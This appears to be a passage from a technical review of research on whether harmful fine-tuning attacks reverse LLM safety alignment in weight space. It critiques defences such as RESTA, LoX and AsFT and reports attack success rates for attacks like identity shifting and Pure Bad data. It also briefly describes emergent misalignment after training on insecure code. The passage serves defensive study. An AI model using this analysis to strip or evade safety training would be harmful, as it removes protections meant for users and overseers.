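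Bhardwaj and colleagues explain this by assuming that benign fine-tuning moves the weights partly along −δ_safe, so that adding δ_safe cancels the damage. The repair would work without any such overlap. Take the straight-line safety margin from the discussion of steep directions, s − g · Δ, with s = 0.5 and g = (1, 1):

| Weight change Δ from the aligned model | Margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning, (1, 0) | −0.5 | Complies |
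| Attack, (0, 2) | −1.5 | Complies |
| Benign fine-tuning plus half the reversed attack, (1, −1) | 0.5 | Refuses |

The benign update and the attack update are at right angles, yet subtracting half the attack update restores the whole margin. The subtraction moves the model toward refusal along a different direction in weight space and leaves the damage from the benign update in place. The tests also lack the random-vector control that Ilharco and colleagues used.

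RESTA's vector cannot show whether attacks reverse safety training. It is defined as the negative of an attack update, so that attack reverses it exactly, whatever the earlier training did.

It may not isolate safety either. Suppose training on safe replies changes the weights by (3, 1) and training on harmful replies changes them by (3, −1), where the first coordinate represents what both runs teach, such as answer format, and the second represents safety. Subtracting the second change from the first gives (0, 2), which removes the shared part. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly subtract the weights of models trained on opposing writing styles. RESTA instead trains only on harmful replies and reverses the change. In this example, that gives (−3, 1), which adds a little safety but removes three times as much of the shared part.

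Tests on newer models fit this concern. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then applied RESTA. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged, each for the original, fine-tuned and repaired model:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
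|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 → 27.4 → 24.9 | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 → 78.2 → 74.2 | 11.3 → 28.3 → 11.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 → 70.1 → 60.7 | 18.2 → 25.3 → 18.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 → 77.0 → 56.3 | 14.2 → 22.1 → 18.3 |

In the three newer models, RESTA removed between 80% and 92% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2, harmful replies also returned almost to their original level, so the repair looks much like undoing the fine-tuning as a whole. In Qwen-2.5, RESTA removed nearly all of the accuracy gain but only half of the added harm. A variant that merges in the instruct model's weights kept more accuracy in all four models and left slightly fewer harmful replies in the two Qwen models, so the supposedly purer safety vector had no clear advantage there.

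*LSSF* (2026) tries to limit the side effects by adding only the leading low-rank components of a safety update. It reports better safety than the fine-tuned model without RESTA's loss of task performance.

Djuhera and colleagues use Δ_align in their own method too, to decide which layers need repair. For a layer's alignment difference V and fine-tuning update X, they compute

ρ = cosine between X and V Vᵀ X

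and replace part of the update with safety-trained weights if ρ is too low. They interpret a low value as an update that is perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. But reversing the sign of X also reverses V Vᵀ X, so ρ stays the same. A layer whose update exactly cancelled Δ_align would score as high as one whose update doubled it. The method did reduce harmful replies in all four models, to 8.8% for Llama-3.1, but the score it uses to choose layers cannot detect a reversal of alignment.

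### Extrapolating only the leading directions

*LoX* (low-rank extrapolation) tests whether a developer can make a model more resistant to fine-tuning attacks before an attacker gets hold of it. It combines extrapolation with the idea that safety occupies a few directions per weight matrix. For the main experiments, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, using DPO on 65,600 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Δ_align therefore comes from one known training run, unlike the difference between Meta's base and chat models, but it still mixes helpfulness with safety.

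The method applies SVD to the alignment difference of each weight matrix. Let U_k hold the first k output directions. The part of the difference that lies along them is

Proj_k(ΔW_align) = U_k U_kᵀ ΔW_align

and the new weights are

W_new = W_base + ΔW_align + α Proj_k(ΔW_align)

With α = 1.25, the leading directions have 2.25 times their trained strength and the others are unchanged. For example, if a difference has singular values 4, 2 and 1 and k is 1, they become 9, 2 and 1.

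To choose k, the researchers rebuilt the model from the base weights plus only the first k directions of each difference. They took the smallest k that brought the attack success rate (ASR) to within one percentage point of the aligned model's. They call this k the effective rank, but it differs from Altaf's entropy measure of the same name. It was 6 for the main model and 3 for each of the three others they tested. Six directions in each of Llama-2-7B's roughly 220 large matrices make about 1,300 in total.

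The result shows that the leading directions are sufficient to produce refusals, but testing whether they are necessary would require removing the first six and keeping the rest. The exact number of directions is also uncertain. The test used 100 harmful requests, so one percentage point is a single reply, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies with some randomness. The researchers tried 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 directions but not 5.

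They then fine-tuned the model with and without the extrapolation:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR without (%) | ASR with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 11 | 0 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 32 | 9 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 52 | 7 |
| Identity shifting, 10 examples that teach total obedience | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Pure Bad, 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

The drop from 63% to 9% on the Pure Bad data is the most striking, because mixing three safety examples into the same data only lowered the ASR to 57%. The extrapolated model learned GSM8K almost as well, with 36.5% accuracy compared with 37.1%.

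Harder training removes much of the protection. With more epochs and a higher learning rate, the most helpful Dolly model reached an ASR of 33% with extrapolation and 60% without. The identity-shifting average covers three widely different runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%. On a Llama-2 model aligned with only 22,500 pairs, extrapolation raised the ASR of the identity-shifting attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, a 2024 model, extrapolation sharply cut the ASR of the identity-shifting attack but barely helped against Alpaca, lowering the ASR from 80% to 77% in one model and from 69% to 66% in another. The paper reports results for the Pure Bad attack only on the main model.

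Another experiment tested different numbers of directions and values of the strength α against the identity attack, again averaging three runs. Without extrapolation, the ASR was 84.3%.

| α | 6 directions | 100 directions | 500 directions | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.6 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| 0.75 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 7.3 | 58.0 | 84.7 |
| 1.25 | 42.3 | 37.6 | 68.3 | – |

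Moderately strengthening the six leading directions made the attack slightly more successful. If those directions simply stored safety, strengthening them should have helped at every α. The best result came from 100 directions, many more than the effective rank. Extrapolating all directions, which is close to ExPO, produced nonsense at α = 1.25, so that cell is empty.

Extrapolation also reduced the main model's helpfulness before any attack. At α = 1.25, its score on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 2.08 to 1.79 with six directions and to 1.53 with all of them. Its refusals shrank to replies such as "No" and "None". Even the starting score of 2.08 is low, so these are weak assistants compared with released chat models. Whether the method would protect a current model is an open question.

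### The landscape around the extrapolated model

*LoX* explains its success with a safety landscape in the style of Peng and colleagues, with the aligned model at the origin. The first direction, d₁, runs from the aligned model to the extrapolated one. The second, d₂, is the average of the fine-tuning updates from the two models, minus its component along d₁. Both are scaled to length 1, so the axes show distances in weight space. On the plots for Alpaca and GSM8K, the aligned model sits in a narrow valley of low ASR, and a short move along d₂ takes it out of the valley. The extrapolated model sits in a wider flat area, where a similar move leaves it safe.

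This is a reasonable account of how extrapolation could help, and it holds even if fine-tuning does not attack the leading directions. If extrapolation raises a safety margin from 1 to 2 and fine-tuning in some unrelated direction lowers it by 1.5, the extrapolated model keeps a margin of 0.5, while the ordinary model drops to -0.5 and fails.

However, the plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the fine-tuned models don't lie on the plotted plane. The markers show only their projections onto it, so the colour under a marker is the ASR of a different model. The plots also cover two benign datasets, so the flat area they show may not extend in the direction of the Pure Bad attack.

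### Does fine-tuning cancel the leading directions?

The method rests on a stronger hypothesis, that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the leading directions of Δ_align. To test it, *LoX* compares the share of the weight difference in those directions before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

R_align = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

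Here ΔW_ft is the fine-tuning update, and both formulas use the leading directions of the original ΔW_align. R_ft was lower than R_align in every case, which the paper interprets as a loss of safety knowledge.

The share can also fall when fine-tuning cancels nothing, because fine-tuning adds to the denominator. If the difference has length 1 and its leading part has length 0.6, R_align is 0.6. An update of length 0.5 at right angles to both the difference and the leading directions leaves the leading part at 0.6 but increases the total length to √(1 + 0.25), or 1.118. R_ft is therefore 0.537, and R_ft / R_align is 0.89.

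The published values fit this innocent explanation closely. Suppose the update is L times as long as ΔW_align, perpendicular to it and spread evenly over all m output directions of a matrix. Any k directions then contain k/m of its squared length, and

R_ft² = (R_align² + L² k/m) / (1 + L²)

The table applies this to the main model with L = 1.5, averaged over the shapes of Llama-2-7B's matrices:

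| k | R_align, reported | R_ft, predicted with no cancellation | R_ft, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.22 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.36 | 0.369 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.52 | 0.531 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.75 | 0.757 |

Adjusting a single number matches all four values to within about 0.01. The paper doesn't report the update's length, but a value of 1.5 is plausible because fine-tuning on GSM8K used ten times the learning rate of the alignment run for about half as many steps.

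*LoX* also finds that models with a higher ratio R_ft / R_align lose less safety. Across four models aligned with 22,500 to 65,600 pairs, the ratio for k = 10 rose from 0.39 to 0.56 and the ASR after fine-tuning fell from 53% to 15%. Dilution would produce the same pattern, because more alignment training should make ΔW_align longer and the same fine-tuning update relatively shorter. A fall in L from 2.4 to 1.5 would account for the whole trend in the ratio. The ASR figures are also noisy, since the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% in different places for the model aligned with the least data. When extrapolation raises R_ft, it does so largely by construction, because it more than doubles the leading directions before fine-tuning begins.

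None of this proves that fine-tuning leaves the leading directions unchanged. If fine-tuning cancelled half of ΔW_align evenly and added a perpendicular part of length 0.75 instead of 1.5, every predicted value in the table would be the same. The ratio depends only on the size of the remaining part relative to the new part, so it cannot distinguish cancellation from dilution. The reversal fraction, calculated within the leading directions, would distinguish them, because a perpendicular update of any length leaves it at zero.

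## Whether an attack moves the weights back toward the base model

*LoX*'s ratio can't separate cancellation from dilution, but a direct comparison of Δ_attack with −Δ_align can. The reversal hypothesis makes two claims about them:

- The cosine between Δ_attack and −Δ_align is well above chance.
- Δ_attack cancels a material share of Δ_align, so the reversal fraction is well above zero.

An attack can point toward the base model and still reverse little of Δ_align, because the fraction it reverses is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the attack update's length to Δ_align's. An update one-twentieth as long as Δ_align can cancel at most 5% of it, even with a cosine of 1. Attack updates are often short, so this limit matters. Shrinking all of Δ_align by 5% would probably not remove refusals, since Peng and colleagues found that Llama-2 stays safe near the chat end of the line between its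 base and chat versions.

### The angle between harmful updates and alignment

*AsFT* reports the most direct measurement of the angle. Its researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on between 10 and 500 harmful examples from each of four datasets and compared each Δ_attack with Δ_align:

| Direction compared with Δ_align | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Update from LLM-LAT data | 0.00085 |
| Update from BeaverTails data | 0.00011 |
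| Update from AdvBench data | 0.00081 |
| Update from HarmBench data | 0.00074 |
| Average of the four | 0.00063 |
| Random direction | 0.0085 |

The number of examples made almost no difference. The average was 0.00060 with 10 examples and 0.00061 with 500.

*AsFT* concludes that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment difference, Δ_align. It also concludes that Δ_align must encode real safety features, because random directions have a higher cosine with it than harmful updates do.

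The second conclusion depends on a random figure that is far too high. The chance formula √(2/(πn)) gives a cosine of 0.0085 when n is about 8,800, but the model has seven billion weights, for which the formula gives about 0.00001. Even a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give only 0.0002. The random comparison may have used much shorter vectors, such as single rows or columns, which have 4,096 or 11,008 entries in this model. Whatever the cause, the harmful and random figures don't share a baseline, so the gap between them is not evidence about safety.

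The average cosine of 0.00063 for harmful fine-tuning is about three times the correct chance baseline if the researchers compared one matrix at a time, and about 65 times if they compared whole models. In both cases, the overlap is only 0.00004% of the update's squared length. That is close to what two unrelated directions would show, so it is evidence against reversal. The paper doesn't give the update lengths needed to calculate how much of Δ_align an attack reverses, but at this cosine even an attack as long as Δ_align would cancel at most 0.063% of it.

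All 24 of the cosines behind these averages are positive. If they are signed values, every attack moved the model very slightly farther from its base, which would also count against the hypothesis. More likely the researchers took absolute values, since signed cosines with random directions would average about zero.

*AsFT* also reports an average effective rank of 179 for the harmful updates, against about 700 for Δ_align and a full rank of about 4,000. The paper's LoRA runs use rank 8, which would cap the effective rank of any one matrix at 8. The figure of 179 must come from full fine-tuning or from a calculation that pools several matrices, and it is hard to use without knowing which.

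### The "narrow safety basin"

*AsFT* next measured how far each of three models could move along Δ_align and along a harmful direction before its refusals failed:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along Δ_align | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

The paper calls this long, thin region a narrow safety basin. This result is more useful than the cosines because it suggests why an attack would not move the weights back along Δ_align. Each training step moves roughly in the direction of steepest descent, and the slope along Δ_align appears to be gentle.

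The measure records the longest safe step in either direction, so a model that stays safe when moved further from the base in the alignment direction would score well even if it quickly lost its refusals when moved back. For Llama-2, the flat region that Peng and colleagues found near the chat model suggests that safety also holds for some distance toward the base. No such check is available here for Qwen-2 or Gemma-2.

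Movement perpendicular to Δ_align is a poor stand-in for harmful movement, although *AsFT* infers from the basin's shape that it is a good one. In a seven-billion-dimensional space, the directions perpendicular to one vector span all the dimensions but one. Harmful updates are perpendicular to Δ_align, but so is nearly all of any benign update, and so are nearly all of the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found a wide safe region.

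### What the penalty restricts

The defence built on this idea adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C) ΔW‖², with C = D (DᵀD)⁻¹ Dᵀ

Here D is the alignment difference for one weight matrix, ΔW is the fine-tuning update to that matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. C is meant to pick out the part of the update that lies along alignment, so that the penalty applies only to the rest.

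If D is a single column, the formula does exactly that. If D is a square, invertible matrix, then (DᵀD)⁻¹ equals D⁻¹(Dᵀ)⁻¹, and

C = D D⁻¹ (Dᵀ)⁻¹ Dᵀ = I

The penalty is then zero for every possible update. The paper's default LoRA runs adapt the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B. These matrices are square, and the difference between two trained checkpoints is almost certainly invertible, however low its effective rank, so the formula, taken literally, would give plain fine-tuning.

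The experiments escape this problem because the researchers replaced C with a cheaper approximation:

Ĉ = D Dᵀ / ‖D‖

Ĉ multiplies each output direction of D by sᵢ²/‖D‖, where sᵢ is the singular value for that direction. A projection would keep each direction whole or remove it, so Ĉ isn't a projection either. If a typical entry of D were 0.001, ‖D‖ would be about 4.1. The 4,096 multipliers add up to ‖D‖, so they would average 0.001, and even a direction with 2% of D's squared norm would have a multiplier of only 0.08. Subtracting Ĉ from I would then change very little, and the penalty would be close to λ‖ΔW‖², which discourages movement in every direction about equally.

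This reading assumes a size for D, but two of the paper's results fit it. In one, the researchers penalised only the part of the update along alignment, and harmful scores stayed high at every λ. They treat this as proof that the direction of the penalty matters, but the penalty may have been too weak. If Ĉ shrinks a typical direction a thousandfold, the squared penalty on that direction is a million times weaker and would do little whichever direction it targeted.

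The other result comes from a variant for developers who have no base model, which estimates a harmful direction from harmful data and steers training away from it. Across five dataset sizes, the average harmful score was 14.8 with no defence, 9.0 with the variant and 3.2 with the standard version. If the standard penalty worked by approximating the harmful direction, blocking a direction estimated from harmful data should work about as well. A general limit on how far the weights move would explain why the variant does worse, since an attack can use many other directions.

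As a defence, the method performs well whatever the reason. The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly news classification, of which between 0% and 20% were harmful:

| Method | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.52 | 83.26% |
| Lisa, applied to the aligned model | 14.48 | 79.94% |
| Safe LoRA, an earlier defence based on Δ_align | 6.76 | 80.98% |
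| *AsFT* | 4.08 | 83.78% |

The gap was widest with 20% harmful data, where the score was 46.8 for plain fine-tuning and 6.0 with the penalty. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10% harmful data, the penalty cut the score from 73.6 to 15.2.

These comparisons don't include a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² of the same strength. Lisa comes closest, but it also trains on safety data. If the plain penalty did equally well, the results would not be evidence that alignment gives a safe direction to move in. The plain penalty would also have a known weakness, since Llama-3.1-8B reached a harmful score of 73 under Lu and colleagues' distance penalty when all the data were harmful.

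### Refusals that return while the edit stays in place

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured the reversal fraction for a weight change whose exact form they knew. They took five instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and removed the refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, except in two models, where they weakened it by different amounts in different layers. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data to see whether refusals would return.

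This is the reverse of an attack, since an edit removes refusals and training then restores them. In both cases, later training brings back a behaviour that an earlier weight change had replaced, so the geometric question is the same.

The training data were 262,144 general instructions from a dataset called OpenOrca. About 0.1% of the replies were refusals, or roughly 260 examples. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

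| Model | Original | After the edit | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |

On average, training removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals. The edit probably still had some effect on SOLAR after training. SOLAR appears to have recovered completely, but the same training raised the refusal rate of an unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%.

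The reversal fraction, here the share of the edit that later training cancelled, averaged 0.09% across 20 runs and never exceeded 0.79%. The runs covered two edits, one affecting refusals and one shortening replies, and two kinds of later training, instruction training and reinforcement learning from a reward model. For the refusal edit followed by instruction training, the mean was 0.27%. Refusals had largely returned even though more than 99% of the edit was still in the weights.

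The size of the update alone nearly rules out a substantial return to the original weights along the refusal direction. In those instruction-training runs, the part of the update along that direction averaged 2.1% of the size of the original weights' component in it. In the Llama models, where the edit had deleted that component entirely, an update of about that size could have restored only about 2% of it, even if it had pointed exactly toward the original weights.

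In the six runs with fully edited Llama models, the update along the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.071 with the pattern that the edit had removed. For single matrices, where these vectors have several thousand entries, chance would give about 0.01. Training therefore leaned toward restoring the old weights but restored almost nothing, which fits the first claim of the reversal hypothesis but not the second. Glass and colleagues write that about 93% of the update along this direction points away from a reversal, a figure they apparently got by subtracting the cosine from 1. Measured by squared length, the share is 99.5%.

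Relative to the original weights, instruction training changed the refusal direction about 2.5 times as much as an average random direction, so it did not simply avoid the edited direction. Most of this change was new rather than a reversal of the edit. Refusals could also have returned through later layers that learned to detect harmful requests from other activations, but Glass and colleagues did not trace the mechanism. They measured only the attention and MLP output matrices they had edited, and the reversal fraction would miss any cancellation that depends on several layers acting together.

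The experiment shows that a behaviour can come back almost completely without substantially reversing the weight change that removed it. It is uncertain how far this applies to attacks, because the edit came from a formula and had rank 1 in each matrix, whereas gradient descent produced Δ_align over a long period of training. Later gradient descent might reverse a trained change more readily than one computed from a formula.

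### A return visible in activations

The best evidence that models return to an earlier state comes from what they compute, not from their weights. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that the long early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. Almost any later training would then tend to pull the model back toward that behaviour.

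To test this, they fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data and tracked the drift in the models' activations. They compared this drift with a "reversion direction", defined from the training history, that points back toward the earlier state. The cosine between the two rose from 0.43 after the first update to 0.65 by step 20, and the share of the drift's squared length along the reversion direction rose from 18% to 42%.

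Blocking movement along the reversion direction during training reduced the share of harmful behaviour afterwards from 19.0% to 8.5%, while the model still learned its task nearly as well. This is stronger evidence than a cosine because it shows that the direction affects safety. However, the block also changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21, which means the model moved away from its earlier state. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from pushing the model in the opposite direction rather than from preventing its return.

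All 24 of Poppi and Lukas's cosine measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in activation space. This is a weak test because activations tend to vary along a few shared directions, so the drifts from two unrelated training runs might also overlap well above chance. Poppi and Lukas don't claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety, and a cosine doesn't measure how much of alignment's effect the drift cancelled.

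These results are compatible with near-perpendicular weight updates. Every layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, so one layer can cancel what another contributes. Suppose two layers with one weight each produce an activation h = w₁x + w₂x:

| Model | w₁ | w₂ | h when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The alignment difference is (1, 0) and the attack update is (0, −1). Because these are at right angles, the reversal fraction is zero and the attack moves the model farther from the base in weight space, but it still returns the activation exactly to its base value.

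In a real model, many weight changes have the same effect on the activations for a given set of prompts, and only a few of them move the weights back along Δ_align. However, the activation result comes from harmless training, while *AsFT* measured its cosines in harmful training, so nobody has yet shown both patterns in the same attack.

The direction of activation drift also seems to matter more than its size. Defences such as Vaccine try to preserve safety by keeping activations close to those of the aligned model. Lu and colleagues found that learning a harmless task moved activations farther than an attack that restored harmful behaviour. A limit on drift loose enough to allow the harmless task would therefore also have allowed the attack.

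### Opposing gradients

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) makes a similar argument about emergent misalignment, attributing it to a return to the base model. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and an instruct model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The base and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful reply, far above the instruct model's. In deeper layers, the misaligned model's activations also moved back toward the base model's, at least along the line between the base and instruct models' average activations.

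The evidence closest to weight space comes from Giordani, who compared gradients from two datasets with identical insecure code as the answers. In one dataset, the prompts explained that the code was for teaching or testing, and earlier work had found that this version did not cause misalignment. In one attention matrix of the instruct model, gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed.

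But Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing, which can make gradients that point in mostly the same direction look opposed. For example, the gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their mean, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The result shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that training on them would move the weights in opposite directions. The comparison also doesn't include Δ_align, so it can't show which gradient, if either, points toward the base model.

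### How similar attack updates are to each other

If attacks worked by moving the weights back along −Δ_align, their updates should resemble one another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *Safety Offset Learning*. They mainly study a kind of benign data that weakens refusals, made up of helpful answers to harmless requests that the aligned model tends to refuse. They suggest that training on it teaches the same switch from refusing to complying as training on harmful data does. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the average harmfulness of replies to AdvBench requests to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 for ordinary benign data and 4.64 for the harmful LLM-LAT data.

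In separate short runs, they trained the model with LoRA on 100 examples of each kind, plus a second harmful dataset called Shadow Alignment, and compared the updates after 25 steps. The comparison covered one type of attention matrix. They also repeated it on the 5% of entries where the refused-but-harmless and ordinary benign updates differed most:

| Pair of updates | Cosine, all entries | Cosine, selected 5% |
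|---|---|---|
| Refused-but-harmless and ordinary benign | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Refused-but-harmless and LLM-LAT | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary benign and LLM-LAT | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Refused-but-harmless and Shadow Alignment | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary benign and Shadow Alignment | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| LLM-LAT and Shadow Alignment | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the refused-but-harmless updates share a component with harmful ones. The measured differences are consistent with this but small. Over all entries, the refused-but-harmless update is 0.01 to 0.03 closer to the harmful updates than the ordinary benign update is. On the selected entries, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.09 for LLM-LAT and from 0.01 to 0.03 for Shadow Alignment.

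The last row of the table matters more for the reversal hypothesis. The updates from two harmful runs on the same model had a cosine of only 0.26. If they shared only a movement back toward the base model, in equal proportion, each would have a cosine of about √0.26, or 0.51, with −Δ_align in these matrices. But the ordinary benign update had a similar cosine, 0.29, with the Shadow Alignment update, even though the benign data barely weakened refusals. Most of the similarity between the harmful runs could therefore come from effects common to any short training run.

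One of LoRA's two matrices usually starts out random and the other at zero. All the runs used the same starting values, and 25 steps would barely change the random matrix, so the updates were confined to much the same small part of weight space. Lu and colleagues' eight harmful runs each started from a different random matrix, and the cosines between their updates were below 0.01. The cosine between two LoRA attacks therefore depends heavily on whether they shared a starting point, and neither set of runs gives a fair estimate for attacks that train all the weights.

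### The chat skills of an attacked model

Behavior alone also gives a reason to doubt that attacks reverse post-training. Attacked models still follow instructions and hold a conversation, skills they learned in the same post-training that taught them to refuse. A model that had returned to its base weights would have lost those skills.

The usual evidence, a retained benchmark score, does little to show whether an attack has moved a model back toward its base model. Lermen and colleagues' attacked Llama-2 model kept its MMLU score, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which the base model also has. Behaviour in conversation is a better test. The Llama-2 base model often repeated the system prompt when Peng and colleagues gave it chat-formatted requests. Wang and colleagues gave 200 ordinary instructions to a Llama-3.1-8B model that fine-tuning on their benign data had made less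 safe. It refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues measured refusals and the variety of the replies, but not their quality.

The training data may also help to preserve the model's chat skills. Harmful examples pair an instruction with a direct answer, so an attack that weakened everything learned in post-training would also train the model on the chat format. However, it seems unlikely that a model could lose its chat skills and relearn them with ten examples and five steps.

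The argument therefore rules out a full return to the base model, but not an attack that reverses only the safety part of Δ_align and leaves the rest alone. *AsFT*'s cosines put a limit on that possibility too. Suppose the safety part holds a share s of the squared length of Δ_align, and that reversing it accounts for a share f of the squared length of Δ_attack. If everything else in the attack is perpendicular to Δ_align, then

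cosine with −Δ_align = √(f · s)

If safety made up 1% of the alignment difference (s) and reversal made up 10% of the attack (f), the cosine would be 0.032, about fifty times the average that *AsFT* reports. To produce that average, f times s would have to be about 0.0000004. With f still at 10%, safety would make up only 0.0004% of the alignment difference.

This result would be strong if it held up, but it comes from one Llama-2 model and a paper whose random baseline is wrong by a wide margin. A better test would measure both the cosine and the reversal fraction against a weight difference that contains little besides safety, such as the one Ponkshe and colleagues made by training base models only on safe replies.

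## Whether safety has a weight subspace of its own

Attacks that don't move the weights back along −Δ_align might still all disturb the same low-dimensional subspace. Several defences assume that a developer can find the subspace safety depends on, protect it, and leave the other directions free for learning new tasks.

### What a safety subspace would have to do

Ponkshe and colleagues set two criteria. Updates that add or remove safety should lie mostly inside the subspace, while updates from unrelated training should lie mostly outside it and leave safety unchanged. If P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, the part of an update Δ inside it is

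share inside = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

A random subspace of k out of M directions holds about k/M of any update, which is the baseline for both criteria.

The first criterion is stricter than a defence needs. In the straight-line model of the safety margin, s − g · Δ, only the part of an update along g affects refusals. Removing that part would preserve refusals even if it made up only 1% of the update's squared length. A behavioural test is more useful in practice. After a developer removes the part of an update inside the subspace, the model should again refuse harmful requests and still perform its new task.

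### Two candidates and two controls

Ponkshe and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They applied SVD to each matrix of Δ_align and kept the first k output directions, U_k, so that P = U_k U_kᵀ. They also trained base models only on safe replies and built a second candidate in the same way from that narrower update.

They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems (useful training) or 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs (harmful training). Each fine-tuning update Δ gives two new models:

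parallel model = aligned weights + PΔ

orthogonal model = aligned weights + (I − P)Δ

Suppose a 3×3 alignment difference is diagonal with entries 4, 2 and 1, and k is 1. The parallel model then keeps only the first row of the update, and the orthogonal model keeps only the other two rows.

One control replaces the first k directions of Δ_align with k of its singular directions picked at random. The other uses the leading directions of a random matrix. All the subspaces kept about the same share of the updates, and this share grew in proportion to k for both useful and harmful training. The leading directions of Δ_align therefore fail the first criterion, because they hold no more of a harmful update than random directions do. Because the shares are about equal, a difference in behaviour between projections can't come from one of them keeping a larger update.

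The safety-only candidate might miss much of what a properly aligned model relies on, because it is built from the update produced by training on safe replies, which made the model only a little safer. GPT-4o mini rated replies to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The Llama-2 base model scored 4.27, the version trained on safe replies 3.54, and Meta's chat model 1.74.

### Keeping the leading directions

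The next table covers the parallel models at k = 50%. It shows harmfulness for models trained on harmful data and mathematics accuracy for models trained on useful data. "Random" is the control that uses a random matrix.

| Model | Harmfulness: aligned | Random half | Leading half | Full update | Accuracy: aligned | Random half | Leading half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
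| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% |

In every model, the leading directions of Δ_align kept more of both the added harm and the added accuracy than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions have a large effect, whatever their purpose.

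The table doesn't quite support the paper's description of the two effects as equal. On average, the leading half kept 54% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half kept 30%. For accuracy, the figures were 47% and 35%. The leading half's advantage over the random half was therefore about twice as large for harmfulness as for mathematical accuracy. The gaps in accuracy itself are only one to three points, so noise could account for much of this difference. If the difference is real, Δ_align leans toward directions that matter for safety, but those directions still carry a lot of other learning.

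"Half" is also accurate only for some matrices, because k is a share of the smaller dimension. In a Llama-2 layer that expands 4,096 values to 11,008, half means 2,048 of the 11,008 output directions, or 19%. This probably explains why Llama-2's harmfulness was only 3.15 even at the 99% setting, compared with 3.41 for the full update.

### Filtering a mixed update

A defence has to deal with updates that mix useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on data that was 20% harmful and removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. They report that harm and accuracy fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harm fell at a similar rate. A safety filter should instead lose less accuracy than random removal for the same reduction in harm.

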